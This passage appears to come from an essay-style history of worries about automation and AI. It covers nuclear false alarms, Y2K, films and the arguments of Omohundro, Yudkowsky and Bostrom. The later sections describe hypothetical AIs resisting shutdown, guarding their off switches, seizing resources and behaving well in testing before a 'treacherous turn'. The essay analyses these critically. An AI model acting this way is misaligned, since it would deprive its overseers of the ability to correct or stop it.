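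One crash is also weak evidence about whether automation has made flying more dangerous overall. Fatal accidents per flight have fallen many times over since the 1960s, partly because of automation. An airline that removed its autopilots to keep its crews in practice would probably cause more deaths than it prevented. A better remedy is to keep the autopilots and pay for pilots to practise flying by hand. In January 2013 the American aviation regulator advised airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often in suitable conditions.

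### A murderer's argument

Between 1978 and 1995 Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematician, posted or planted sixteen bombs, murdering three people and injuring 23 others. In September 1995 *The Washington Post* printed his long manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, after he threatened to kill again if nobody published it. Nothing in the manifesto excuses his crimes. One passage matters here because other writers took it up, and the soundness of its reasoning doesn't depend on who wrote it.

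Kaczynski wrote that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions would bring better results. In time, the decisions needed to keep society running might become too complex for people to make intelligently. The machines would then be in effective control, without any revolt by the machines or deliberate surrender by people. Nobody could stop them, because people would rely on them so much that "turning them off would amount to suicide."

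Butler had reached the argument's conclusion in 1863, and Michael had described much of its mechanism in 1962. The argument is strong because each step is sensible on its own, so there may never be a moment at which a reasonable person would refuse. But it assumes that people keep no alternatives. They can maintain older methods alongside the new ones, as Vacca expected Italian managers to do, or switch off one system while the others keep running. Whether they will accept that burden is uncertain, but Kaczynski writes as though nobody would ever notice the drift. "Control" is also a doubtful word for machines that may have no aims. In the next paragraph he considers a different outcome, closer to *Dune*, in which a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs everyone else.

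Kaczynski's argument does not support his remedy, which was to destroy industrial society. He admitted that a sudden breakdown would kill many people, because the world could no longer feed its population without advanced technology. By his own account, turning off the machines in 1995 would already have been close to suicide.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and did not learn until he turned the page that Kaczynski had written it. He quoted it at length near the start of "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and, in his view, criminally insane. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy had felt he might be next. But he wrote that he saw "some merit in the reasoning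 in this single passage".

Joy asked the computer designer Danny Hillis about such futures. Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. He seems to have meant this as reassurance, but in Kaczynski's account people become dependent by gradually getting used to things. Joy then turned to his fear that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would produce things that copy themselves, and that a few people with the right knowledge could use them to cause enormous destruction. He proposed giving up some lines of research. This might stop a dangerous invention, but it would do little to keep people from slowly coming to rely on useful inventions already common in offices.

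### Old skills for new

Pixar's film *WALL-E* (2008), directed by Andrew Stanton, presented dependence on machines to a family audience. In the film, people have left an Earth covered in rubbish and have lived on a luxury spaceship for seven centuries. They ride everywhere in floating chairs, drink their meals and talk to each other through screens, and their bones have shrunk. The ship's machines serve them without resentment. When an accident breaks one passenger's screen, she looks around and notices the ship's swimming pool for the first time.

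The film's villain is the ship's autopilot, which tries to stop the captain returning to Earth. It is following a secret order given seven hundred years earlier, when the planet seemed beyond saving. The captain struggles to his feet and switches it off. This frees everyone safely, because the rest of the ship keeps working. The passengers go home and learn to farm with the help of robots. Forster's 1909 story has almost the same idea, but nearly everyone in it dies. Stanton's ending is more cheerful and makes a point that Kaczynski missed, that people can rely less on machines without giving them up.

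The American writer Nicholas Carr used real cases to warn about lost skill in *The Glass Cage* (2014). He discussed pilots, including the crew of Flight 447, as well as doctors, architects and Inuit hunters in the Canadian Arctic. Hunters around Igloolik had long found their way across the ice by reading winds, snowdrifts and stars. Younger hunters began using satellite navigation, and some got into serious trouble when a receiver broke or its batteries froze.

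Carr's best experimental evidence came from the Dutch psychologist Christof van Nimwegen, who had volunteers solve a logic puzzle on a computer. Some used software that showed which moves were allowed, and others had to work this out for themselves. The helped group progressed faster at first, but the unhelped group overtook them and made fewer wrong moves. Eight months later, the unhelped group solved the puzzle almost twice as fast as the other group. The task was very different from medicine or flying, but experiments on AI and skill in the 2020s used much the same design.

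The usual reply is that people have always traded old skills for new ones. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story in which a king warns that writing will weaken people's memories. It may well have done so, but few people would give up writing to get those memories back. Carr quoted the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who wrote in 1911 that civilisation advances by extending the number of important operations we can perform without thinking about them. For example, someone who no longer does long division can think about what the numbers mean.

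Carr answered that software often takes over the thinking and leaves people to watch. That is true of some jobs but not others, and he chose cases that suited his argument. A more useful test is whether people need the old skill when the new machine fails. Drivers have lost nothing important by not knowing how to ride a horse, because riding would not help them mend a car. But a pilot whose autopilot disconnects has to fly by hand, and a hunter whose GPS receiver freezes has to navigate by reading the snow. In such cases, the machine is worth adopting only if somebody on the spot keeps practising the old skill, even though the machine was usually meant to make that practice unnecessary.

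## False nuclear alarms, killer computers on film and the Year 2000 problem, 1979 to 2000

Missile-warning officers in the Cold War had a job much like the one Bainbridge described. They watched equipment that almost never showed anything important, and if it showed an attack, they had a few minutes to decide whether to believe it. A Soviet land-based missile took about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine could arrive sooner. In November 1979, June 1980 and September 1983, American or Soviet equipment falsely reported attacks.

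In the American system, satellites and radars looked for missiles, computers analysed the data, and people in four command posts judged the result. The main post, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, belonged to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command. Small alarms were common because the satellites detected heat, which many things besides rockets give off. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 3,703 routine conferences between the posts in the eighteen months to June 1980. In another 147 conferences, officers considered a possible threat to North America. Four times they went on to a "threat assessment conference" with more senior people, but they never reached the last stage, which would have brought in the President.

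### A simulated attack on live screens

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens in several command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. Newspapers reported that someone at NORAD had loaded a training tape by mistake, which is still the explanation in most accounts. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the cause was test software that simulated an attack and somehow reached the live display. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

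Launch crews for Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning. At least ten fighters took off, and the aircraft from which the President would command a nuclear war took off without him. Meanwhile, officers checked the raw data from the satellites and radars and found no missiles, as Geoffrey Forden of MIT explains in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. The test data was live for three minutes, and after eight minutes NORAD was confident that no attack was under way, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. According to the headline of a later National Security Archive posting, NORAD concluded the opposite after eight minutes. That is hard to reconcile with NORAD officers' statement to Senator Hart that December that they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the start.

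The alarm had been easy to foresee. NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds. After the alarm they paid $16 million for one, but it was not ready until September 1980. In March 1980, test data entered the system as real on two consecutive days, according to memos in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). Officers recognised the mistake both times and no forces moved.

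### Zeros that turned into twos

The false alarms of June 1980 came from a test message that NORAD continuously sent the other command posts to check that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip began to replace some of the zeros with twos, so that 000 might become 002 or 200. NORAD had no display of what it was sending out, and its own screens showed nothing wrong.

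At about 2.25 a.m. Washington time on 3 June, a screen at Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed two missiles launched from submarines, then 200 eighteen seconds later. The duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft and told them to start their engines. The screen cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's screen at one point showed 220 missiles that had already landed. Hart and Goldwater found that all the posts had concluded within minutes that the data was wrong, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different posts saw different numbers.

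They still took half an hour to stop. According to a minute-by-minute reconstruction on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference at 2.49, after NORAD had reported several times that there was no attack. The conference set off further precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. The conference ended at 2.57, by which time real missiles would have arrived.

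Three days later, engineers managed to reproduce the fault. Although everyone by then had reason to distrust the display, Strategic Air Command again sent its crews to their aircraft and kept up the alert for about 15 minutes.

Robert Gates, who later became Secretary of Defense, described a call that probably came on 3 June 1980. He wrote that an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that America had to hit back and was a minute away from telephoning Carter when the aide rang to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places the call in November 1979, and Gates mentions exercise tapes, which fits that date. But Forden puts the November alarm shortly before 9 a.m., and Kimball (2019), writing in *Arms Control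 Today*, dates the call to 3 June. If Kimball is right, the aide reported the missiles to Brzezinski after the officers who received the alarm had stopped believing it.

Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had "in no way" been close to war, since starting a bomber's engines is many steps short of ordering an attack. The General Accounting Office, which audits for Congress, testified in 1985 that the false warnings had brought American forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both descriptions seem fair. The officers were a long way from launching missiles, but they had taken real military steps because of a worn-out chip, and the Soviet Union might have noticed. When reporters asked whether an American alert could set off a Soviet one, a defence official could only hope that the Soviets had safeguards as good as America's.

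GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) described the failures of November and June as preventable. NORAD changed the format of the test message, added checks on outgoing warnings and installed the missing display. These were sensible repairs for those two faults, but four years later GAO found that false events were still occurring.

### Petrov's five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker near Moscow that received the reports. The timing made the false alarm more dangerous, because three and a half weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board.

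The satellites' designers had tried to prevent this kind of mistake. Soviet satellites looked at the planet's edge, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space, while American satellites looked straight down at the earth, where sunlit clouds can resemble rocket flames. That night the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight into the sensor. A program should have filtered out the reflections but did not, according to RFE/RL.

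Petrov decided that the warning was false. He reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the new system. Ground radar showed nothing unusual, as Physics Today notes, although missiles would have taken some minutes to come into the radar's view. His superiors first praised him and later reprimanded him over his paperwork.

Petrov could not have launched missiles himself. He would have passed the warning up to people who had other information and strong reasons to hesitate, and nobody knows what they would have done. He may not have prevented a war by himself, but he did stop a false report from reaching frightened leaders who would have had very little time to examine it.

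Petrov's reasoning was good, but it would have failed in November 1979, when the false attack was as large as planners expected a real one to be. Checking the sensors, as the American officers did, would have helped him less, because the fault was in his sensor.

### What a good record proves

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used American nuclear forces to test the argument between Perrow, who thought accidents were inevitable in some systems, and the Berkeley researchers, who thought good organisations could avoid them. The nuclear forces had money, discipline and an overwhelming reason to be careful, so if any organisation could avoid accidents, they should have been able to. But Sagan found in the archives a long series of close calls that outsiders had not known about.

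An earlier false alarm closely resembled the one in 1979. On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, NORAD heard that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. No one discovered that a radar operator had put in a test tape until the expected explosion failed to happen. Sagan summarised this and other cases in Sagan and Waltz's *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (revised edition, 2003). He argued that organisations learn poorly from such events because senior people find it easier to blame an operator than to change a procedure, and operators who expect blame keep quiet.

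Sagan also showed how a backup can create a danger. Strategic Air Command worried that if its radar station at Thule in Greenland went silent, nobody would know whether the radio had failed or the Soviets had attacked. NORAD installed sensors there to detect a nuclear explosion, and Strategic Air Command kept a bomber circling overhead as a further check. The bomber carried nuclear weapons. If it had crashed and one had exploded, it would have looked like proof of a Soviet attack. A bomber did crash near Thule in January 1968, but there was no nuclear explosion.

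Engineers can reply that no false alarm has ever led to a launch. In a 2024 paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, Nancy Leveson, who has worked on the safety of complex systems for about 40 years, gives most of the credit to very conservative engineering. But the same event can show that the safeguards work or that luck is running out, a difficulty Sagan called "the catch 22 of close calls", as quoted in a Hudson Institute paper.

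That all three false alarms passed without nuclear war is weak evidence of how good the safeguards were. If each alarm had carried a one-in-ten chance of war, which would be an appalling risk, the chance of getting through all three would still have been 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. It is more useful to ask what prevented war each time.

In 1979 and 1980 the main safeguard was a second source of information that did not share the fault. The errors arose in computers and communications, so the satellites and radars still gave correct readings, and people had been trained to check them. This supports Leveson. But the officers made their checks in fairly calm times, and Sagan pointed out that a false alarm might have coincided with a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. A coinciding test was a realistic possibility. On 15 March 1980 a Soviet submarine exercise produced a missile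 track that seemed to point at the United States, and officers called a threat assessment conference. If NORAD's chip had failed that day, the sensors would have partly confirmed the false display. On balance, the safeguards worked against the faults they met, but Sagan was right that officials had too much confidence in them. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown had told Carter that human safeguards left "no chance" of any irretrievable action.

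In the 1980s the Soviet Union also developed Perimeter, a system that relied less on people. It could arrange a retaliatory strike if nuclear bombs were exploding and the country's leaders had stopped responding. It was closer than any American system to the one in *Colossus*, but a few officers in a bunker still had to take the last step.

### *WarGames* reaches the White House

John Badham's film *WarGames* opened in June 1983, three months before Petrov's alarm. In it, the Air Force discovers that some missile crews would refuse to fire, and replaces them with a computer that continually simulates nuclear wars. A teenager looking for video games dials into it by accident and asks to play "Global Thermonuclear War". The computer shows a simulated Soviet attack on NORAD's screens, and officers prepare to respond.

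They soon learn that the attack is simulated, but the computer keeps trying to win and starts searching for the real launch codes. It is not malicious, but it cannot tell a game from a war, which is almost exactly the argument Wiener made in 1960. A general wants to unplug the machine, but an adviser explains that the computers in the missile silos would interpret a shutdown as the destruction of NORAD and launch. The teenager gets the computer to play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that some games have no winner. It then simulates every nuclear war it knows and gives up.

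The first half of the film is close to what happened at NORAD in 1979. The plot of the second half depends on a computer that can launch missiles, which NORAD's could not do.

President Reagan watched the film at Camp David on 4 June, according to The War Zone's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously*. A few days later he described the plot to a meeting of officials and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether someone could break into the country's most sensitive computers. Vessey replied a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think." According to Kaplan (2016), a journalist's history of cyber war, Reagan's question led, through a series of memos and studies, to NSDD-145, a classified directive on the security of government computers and telecommunications that he signed fifteen months later, in September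 1984.

The sequence of events is well documented. The film made the President want an answer from officials about computer security, but experts already knew about the problem. /Film's *Why Ronald Reagan Was Terrified Of A Beloved '80s Movie* points out that the engineer Willis Ware had been warning about it for over a decade. Vessey could hardly have answered within a week if nobody had studied the subject.

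The directive also dealt with only one of the film's two dangers, intruders like the teenager Reagan had asked about. It did not address machines that mistake a game for a war. It gave the National Security Agency a leading part in keeping intruders out of government systems, but Congress was uneasy about a spy agency having that role and took back much of the agency's authority over civilian computers in 1987.

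### Machines with a will

James Cameron's *The Terminator* came out in October 1984, a month after Reagan signed the directive. A soldier from the future explains that the military built a powerful defence network, connected it to everything and trusted it to run everything. The network became intelligent, saw all people as a threat and "decided our fate in a microsecond". It started a nuclear war, and in the soldier's own time its machines are hunting the survivors.

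In the sequel, *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), the network, Skynet, gets this power because computer-controlled bombers had flown with a perfect record, so the government removed people from decisions about strategic defence. When Skynet becomes self-aware, its frightened operators try to switch it off. It defends itself by firing missiles at Russia, knowing that Russia's reply will destroy its enemies at home. The first half of this story, about misplaced trust, is believable. Strategic Air Command trusted a display because it had nearly always been right. But a real warning system that people trust too much can cause a disaster by being wrong, even if it never becomes self-aware.

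*The Matrix* (1999), by the Wachowskis, combines revolt with dependence. People have lost a war against intelligent machines, during which they darkened the sky to cut off the machines' solar power. The machines now grow human beings in pods and run on their body heat and electricity, while a computer simulation of the late twentieth century keeps the prisoners docile. This would not work as a power source, because people give off no more energy than they take in as food, and the machines would get more power by burning the food.

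The film is more interesting as a picture of dependence. Morpheus, who leads a band of rebels, warns that many prisoners are "so hopelessly dependent on the system that they will fight to protect it". One of his crew betrays him in return for a comfortable place back inside the simulation. The machines also need people, much as Butler's did in 1863. If the machines stopped, the free rebels would be saved, but most of the prisoners would presumably die in their pods. In the first sequel (2003), an old councillor in the rebels' underground city remarks that its people could smash the machines that serve them, but would then have to think about their light, heat and air.

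These two films shaped the popular image of a dangerous computer far more than any report on NORAD did, and they made it less like the real incidents. Test data, a faulty chip and sunlight on clouds caused the actual alarms. The equipment had no aims, and the danger was that people would believe its false warnings. *WarGames* kept some of this, but Skynet and the machines of *The Matrix* act deliberately.

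### Two digits for the year

While *The Matrix* was still in cinemas, governments were preparing for a computer failure that involved no machine intelligence. Programmers in the 1950s and 1960s had very little memory to work with, so they stored only the last two digits of each year and had the program supply the "19". The practice continued after memory was no longer scarce. Many of the old programs were still running in the 1990s, and newer ones had to exchange dates with them.

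Take a program that works out a person's age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. For someone born in 1935:

- In 1999 it calculates 99 − 35 = 64, which is correct.
- In 2000 it calculates 00 − 35 = −35, when the answer should be 65.

Depending on how it is written, the program may then stop with an error or refuse a pension to someone whose age it has calculated as minus 35. If it has no room to store a minus sign, it may record the person as 35, which is worse because 35 is a plausible age and people are less likely to notice the error. The same fault could make a bank card expiring in "00" appear a century out of date. Some programs also left out 29 February 2000 because of a separate mistake. Years that end a century are usually not leap years, but those divisible by 400 are.

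Each correction was simple. Programmers could store all four digits of the year or use a rule, such as treating 00 to 29 as the 2000s and 30 to 99 as the 1900s. The expensive part was finding every date in millions of lines of old code and then testing the result.

The Canadian consultant Peter de Jager drew wide attention to the Year 2000 problem with his article "Doomsday 2000", published in *Computerworld* in September 1993. By 1998 the Wall Street economist Edward Yardeni put the chance of a worldwide recession at 70 per cent. The American writer Gary North told readers of his website to expect the end of banking, electricity and most of modern civilisation. People prepared by buying generators and tinned food.

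These forecasts resemble Vacca's dark age, but they explained better why many systems would fail together. Vacca's scenario depended on several systems failing at once by coincidence, whereas the date change would reach every unrepaired computer in a time zone at the same moment. Because the date was known in advance, everyone would also find out whether the forecasts were right, which is unusual for predictions of collapse.

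Governments and firms spent heavily on repairs. The consultancy Gartner estimated the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $600 billion, and the US Department of Commerce put the American share at about $100 billion. Over the New Year, Russian and American officers monitored missile-warning data together at a base in Colorado, in case a date error produced another false alarm.

Very little went wrong when the year 2000 began. A ground station that processed data from American spy satellites failed for several hours. Some monitoring equipment at Japanese nuclear plants malfunctioned without affecting safety. A video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250 in late fees, at $2.50 a day, because its computer calculated that a tape was a hundred years overdue.

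The most serious known case was in Sheffield, England, where a hospital computer used pregnant women's ages to estimate the risk of Down's syndrome. From January 2000 it got the ages wrong, and nobody noticed until May. More than 150 women received wrong results, and four whom the computer had classed as low risk had babies with the condition. Like the pension program that records a 65-year-old as 35, the computer kept running and produced believable numbers.

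### Did the repairs prevent a disaster?

After the quiet New Year, those who had done the work said that it had succeeded, while others said that consultants had frightened the world into wasting a fortune. The quiet night was consistent with both accounts, just as the three harmless alarms were consistent with both Sagan's view and that of his critics. Unlike the alarms, however, the Year 2000 problem allowed a comparison, because some countries had done much less work than others.

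Italy started its Year 2000 repairs late and spent little on them. Russia and Ukraine spent very little compared with the United States, and the American government was worried enough to let non-essential embassy staff leave both countries before the New Year. All three countries had only minor problems. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that their experience, and the similar experience of small businesses that had not prepared, showed that most of the spending had been unnecessary. On this view, it would have been cheaper to repair the most important systems and fix the rest when they failed.

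The comparison is strong evidence against North. If unrepaired computers could bring down a country's electricity and banks, that should have happened somewhere. It did not, partly because much of the equipment that runs power stations and railways either does not use the year or does nothing important with it.

It is weaker evidence that the repairs were a waste. Russia and Ukraine relied less on computers than the United States did, and had more staff who could still work by hand. The countries that spent little also benefited from those that spent a lot, because Microsoft, IBM and other suppliers sold the same corrected products everywhere. A country that began repairs in 1999 could still get work done by copying methods that others had spent years developing.

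A better comparison would be between an unrepaired system and a repaired one of the same kind, and tests before 2000 provided some of these. When Chrysler set the clocks forward at one of its car plants, the security system shut down and no one could leave. Programmers found many similar faults in payrolls, pensions and bank records, and it is hard to believe that all of them would have been harmless. Doing nothing would therefore most likely have caused costly disruption, though far short of a collapse, with months of wrong bills, late payments and occasional tragedies like the one in Sheffield, mostly in rich countries with many old computers.

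Whether $100 billion was too much to spend depends on what people could reasonably have believed beforehand. The sum was about 1 per cent of America's annual output, so on a simple calculation the repairs were worth it if they removed a one-in-ten chance of losing a tenth of a year's output. One in ten might have been a sensible estimate in 1996. By late 1999, after years of testing had shown that most infrastructure was safe, that estimate was probably too high, and some of the last-minute spending is difficult to defend.

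The repairs also tested Weizenbaum's claim that old programs which nobody understands become impossible to change. He was right that organisations could not do without such programs. Firms brought programmers out of retirement to read code in languages that few younger people had learned, and some found they had lost the source code of programs they used every day. But people regained enough understanding of the programs to correct them. They had unusual advantages, because they knew what the fault was, could test for it by changing a computer's clock, and had a deadline that no manager could postpone.

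## From rebellion to wrongly specified goals, 2000 to 2022

In *March of the Machines* (1997), Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, argued that machines would become more intelligent than people and would then almost inevitably take over. According to the book's blurb, robots would have the brain power of cats within five years and would be more intelligent than humans in ten to fifty.

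Warwick's machines need not start out hostile. Companies automate to save money, and armies give their weapons more independence because rival armies are doing the same. Some machines can modify themselves, and those that change towards a "will to survive" are more likely to resist attempts to turn them off, so presumably they are the ones that last.

This argument relies on a kind of natural selection, but as long as people decide which machines to keep and copy, a machine that resists its owner is a faulty product. Resistance would spread only among machines that copied themselves, or where buyers wanted it, as an army might want a robot that the enemy cannot disable. Warwick also tended to treat machines as people. John Durant complained in the *New Statesman* about a passage suggesting that the chess computer Deep Blue had deliberately let Garry Kasparov win their 1996 match after showing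 him who was the better player.

Over the next two decades, Steve Omohundro, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom developed an argument that requires only a machine that is very good at achieving a goal, without natural selection or a proud computer.

### A chess robot that guards its plug

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the American computer scientist Omohundro argued that a system with a harmless goal can still be harmful. He also made this argument in a ten-minute talk that March, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), using the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

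He defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is and however engineers built the system. A better algorithm would help the robot in every later game, so it has a strong reason to improve its own software. It also has a reason to make its preferences consistent, since someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever and never be better off. The robot should protect its goal from changes, because a book-loving machine reprogrammed to burn books will do badly by its original standard. It should also acquire more computers and energy, which would help it play better, and avoid being turned off, which would stop it from playing.

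Suppose the robot gets one point per game and could play 10,000 games in the coming year, but its owner is about to unplug it after 100. Guarding the plug would take as long as five games. The robot expects 100 points if it lets the owner unplug it and 9,995 if it guards the plug. It gets no points for letting people unplug it, so it has a reason to guard the plug even if it does not fear death or dislike its owner.

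An obvious remedy is to award the robot points for being unplugged. But if the award is too small, the robot will still guard the plug, and if it is too large, the robot may misbehave so that its owner will unplug it. Omohundro defined his drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so a lot depends on how hard they are to counteract. He doubted that simple prohibitions would work, because a robot with a built-in revulsion at changing its own code might write a second program to do the work instead.

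Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, recalled people at his lectures standing up, red in the face and screaming, although his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble explaining the idea to friends. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post by Responsible Intelligent Systems on a Utrecht University website, argued more calmly that talk of an algorithm's "goals" is at best a useful way of speaking, and that such algorithms could not be dangerous in the way Omohundro suggested. An ordinary chess program is certainly not dangerous in that way, because it searches only among legal chess moves and cannot act to stop someone unplugging it. Omohundro's argument applies only to a system that can act in the outside world and predict how being turned off would affect its goal, and nobody had built a very capable system of that kind in 2008.

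### Cheesecakes and smiling faces

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in California, argued that people find such a machine hard to imagine because they habitually predict another mind by imagining themselves in the other's place. His argument appears in a draft chapter (Yudkowsky, 2006) that was published in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2008. Even film-makers who want to show a cold machine do this. In *The Matrix*, the program Agent Smith is expressionless until he interrogates a prisoner, when his face shows ordinary human disgust.

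Yudkowsky also described a mistake he called the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy. Someone reasons that because a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes. The argument leaves out any motive for baking them. People make the same mistake when they argue that AI will wipe out humanity, or cure diseases, because it could. Much of the fiction about hostile machines also left out the motive, or made it hatred.

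In his own account of motive, he compares a powerful AI to a friend driving him to the airport in a strange city. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict the turns. Similarly, if engineers give a machine the wrong goal, they cannot list in advance all the harmful actions they should forbid.

Yudkowsky's main example was a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, in which machines would learn to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language, and more intelligent machines would then treat human happiness as their reward. Yudkowsky answered that a weak machine could obtain smiles only by pleasing people, while a very powerful one might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. The machine would therefore seem to work until it became dangerous. Some replied that a clever machine would know what its makers meant. He said that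 the code is the AI itself, not a set of instructions that the AI checks and hands back if there is a mistake. Hibbard disputed the analogy, and had by then revised his proposal so that people's agreement would help to correct the machine's idea of happiness.

Yudkowsky also made Good's "intelligence explosion" more precise by comparing it to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement to an AI leads to an average of 0.9994 further improvements, one improvement produces 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9994), or about 1,667, in total, and then the process dies out. If the figure is 1.0006, the total has no limit. The comparison shows how slow progress could suddenly become fast, but not whether the real figure is above or below 1.

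### The paperclip-maker

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, supplied the example that most people remember. Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), imagined well-meaning programmers who make a mistake and build a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips. It turns the earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. He developed the reasoning in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Put together, the argument has four premises:

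1. A system can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any final goal. Bostrom called this the *orthogonality thesis*.
2. Instrumental convergence, which helped to explain *Colossus*, applies to a wide range of final goals. The shared intermediate goals include staying in operation, keeping the final goal unchanged, becoming more capable, and acquiring resources.
3. A system far more capable than people could pursue those intermediate goals even if people opposed it.
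4. Its makers could easily give it a final goal that leaves out something people need, because simple goals are easier to build in than human values.

Unless the makers get the goal right, such a system would therefore probably take what people need to live and stop them from interfering.

In the paperclip example, the machine starts as a good factory manager. It buys wire cheaply and keeps the equipment running, and its owner is delighted. As it becomes more capable, it obtains more steel, energy and computing power, because shortages of these limit its output. Eventually the owner has enough paperclips and tries to switch it off. The machine would make no paperclips while off, so it prevents this, perhaps by persuading the owner to wait. In the end, people are using land and metal that could become paperclips, and they may try to switch it off again. They are also, in Yudkowsky's words,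 "made out of atoms which it can use for something else." The machine has had the same goal throughout and has never been angry with anyone.

The first premise is easier to defend than it sounds, because Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction and planning, which does not include kindness or moral insight. The economist Bryan Caplan, who was sceptical of the danger, agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" when he answered a list of premises from Yudkowsky (Caplan 2016). But the thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to build. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defended only a narrower version.

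The second premise also offers some hope, because a superintelligence that protects its final goal will protect a friendly one too. Yudkowsky made the same point by saying he would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder. The third premise is the least certain, since it depends on how far AI can surpass the people and other machines around it.

### What was new since 1960

The owner of Wiener's bottle factory only had to notice the problem in time to stop it, but the owner of the paperclip factory might notice in time and still fail, because the machine has a reason to keep running. The paperclip example is therefore a more serious answer to the old reassurance that people can always pull the plug.

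The computer scientist Stuart Russell, writing in Scientific American, quoted Wiener's warning and then gave an example that answers Samuel's claim that a machine has no will. A robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its own off switch, because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off. Its makers did not give it this goal, and it needs no survival instinct. In Samuel's terms, disabling the switch is a "subsidiary intention" derived from the errand.

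Bostrom also argued that good behavior in testing doesn't show that a system is safe. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book, describes a future in which driverless trucks crash less often as their software improves, and everyone concludes that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more capable system in isolation, find that it behaves well, and release it. But a system with the wrong goal would also behave well while it was weak, because misbehaving would get it shut down. Bostrom called the later change to bad behavior a *treacherous turn*. The system need not have planned it all along. A machine told to make its project's sponsor happy might give helpful answers for years until it worked out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would do the job more reliably.

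In 2014 the philosopher John Danaher wrote on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, that he expected critics to attack Bostrom's forms of reasoning as weak points, and this one is an obvious candidate. If a safe machine and a dangerous one would both behave well, no amount of good behaviour can refute the warning. This is a real difficulty, but mainly for evidence from behaviour. Researchers might still find evidence by examining a system's inner workings, or by catching a less capable system that hides its aims badly.

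### Does intelligence want power?

The psychologist Steven Pinker thought such forecasts "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He argued that despots and serial killers are products of natural selection in one species of primate, and that "being smart is not the same as wanting something." Katja Grace quoted him in *Superintelligence 12*, her notes for a 2014 reading group on Bostrom's book.

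Pinker's criticism works well against *The Terminator* and parts of Warwick's work. It works less well against Bostrom, whose first premise is also that intelligence and goals are separate. Bostrom's paperclip-maker has no desire to rule anyone. Pinker also pointed out how many things would have to go right for an evil genius to build a robot army in secret, but the programmers in Bostrom's story mean well and make a mistake.

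A stronger objection is that the paperclip-maker pursues a single fixed goal without limit, and nobody has to build such a machine. One reader of Grace's notes pointed out that people usually settle for a good enough option, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. Bostrom had considered a machine whose goal is to make only 32 paperclips. It makes them, but its estimate of the probability that it has counted correctly never reaches 100 per cent. If that estimate starts at 99.9 per cent and each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, the first check adds 0.09 of a percentage point, the second adds 0.009, and the gain never falls to zero. If checking has no downside and no other action serves the goal better, the machine will keep checking and acquire more resources to check with.

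But a small penalty for each check is enough to stop it. If the penalty equals what 0.01 of a percentage point is worth to the machine, it will check once and then stop. Modest goals can therefore produce modest behaviour if engineers penalise effort. They would still have to assign a value to everything else people care about, because the machine will give no weight to anything they leave out.

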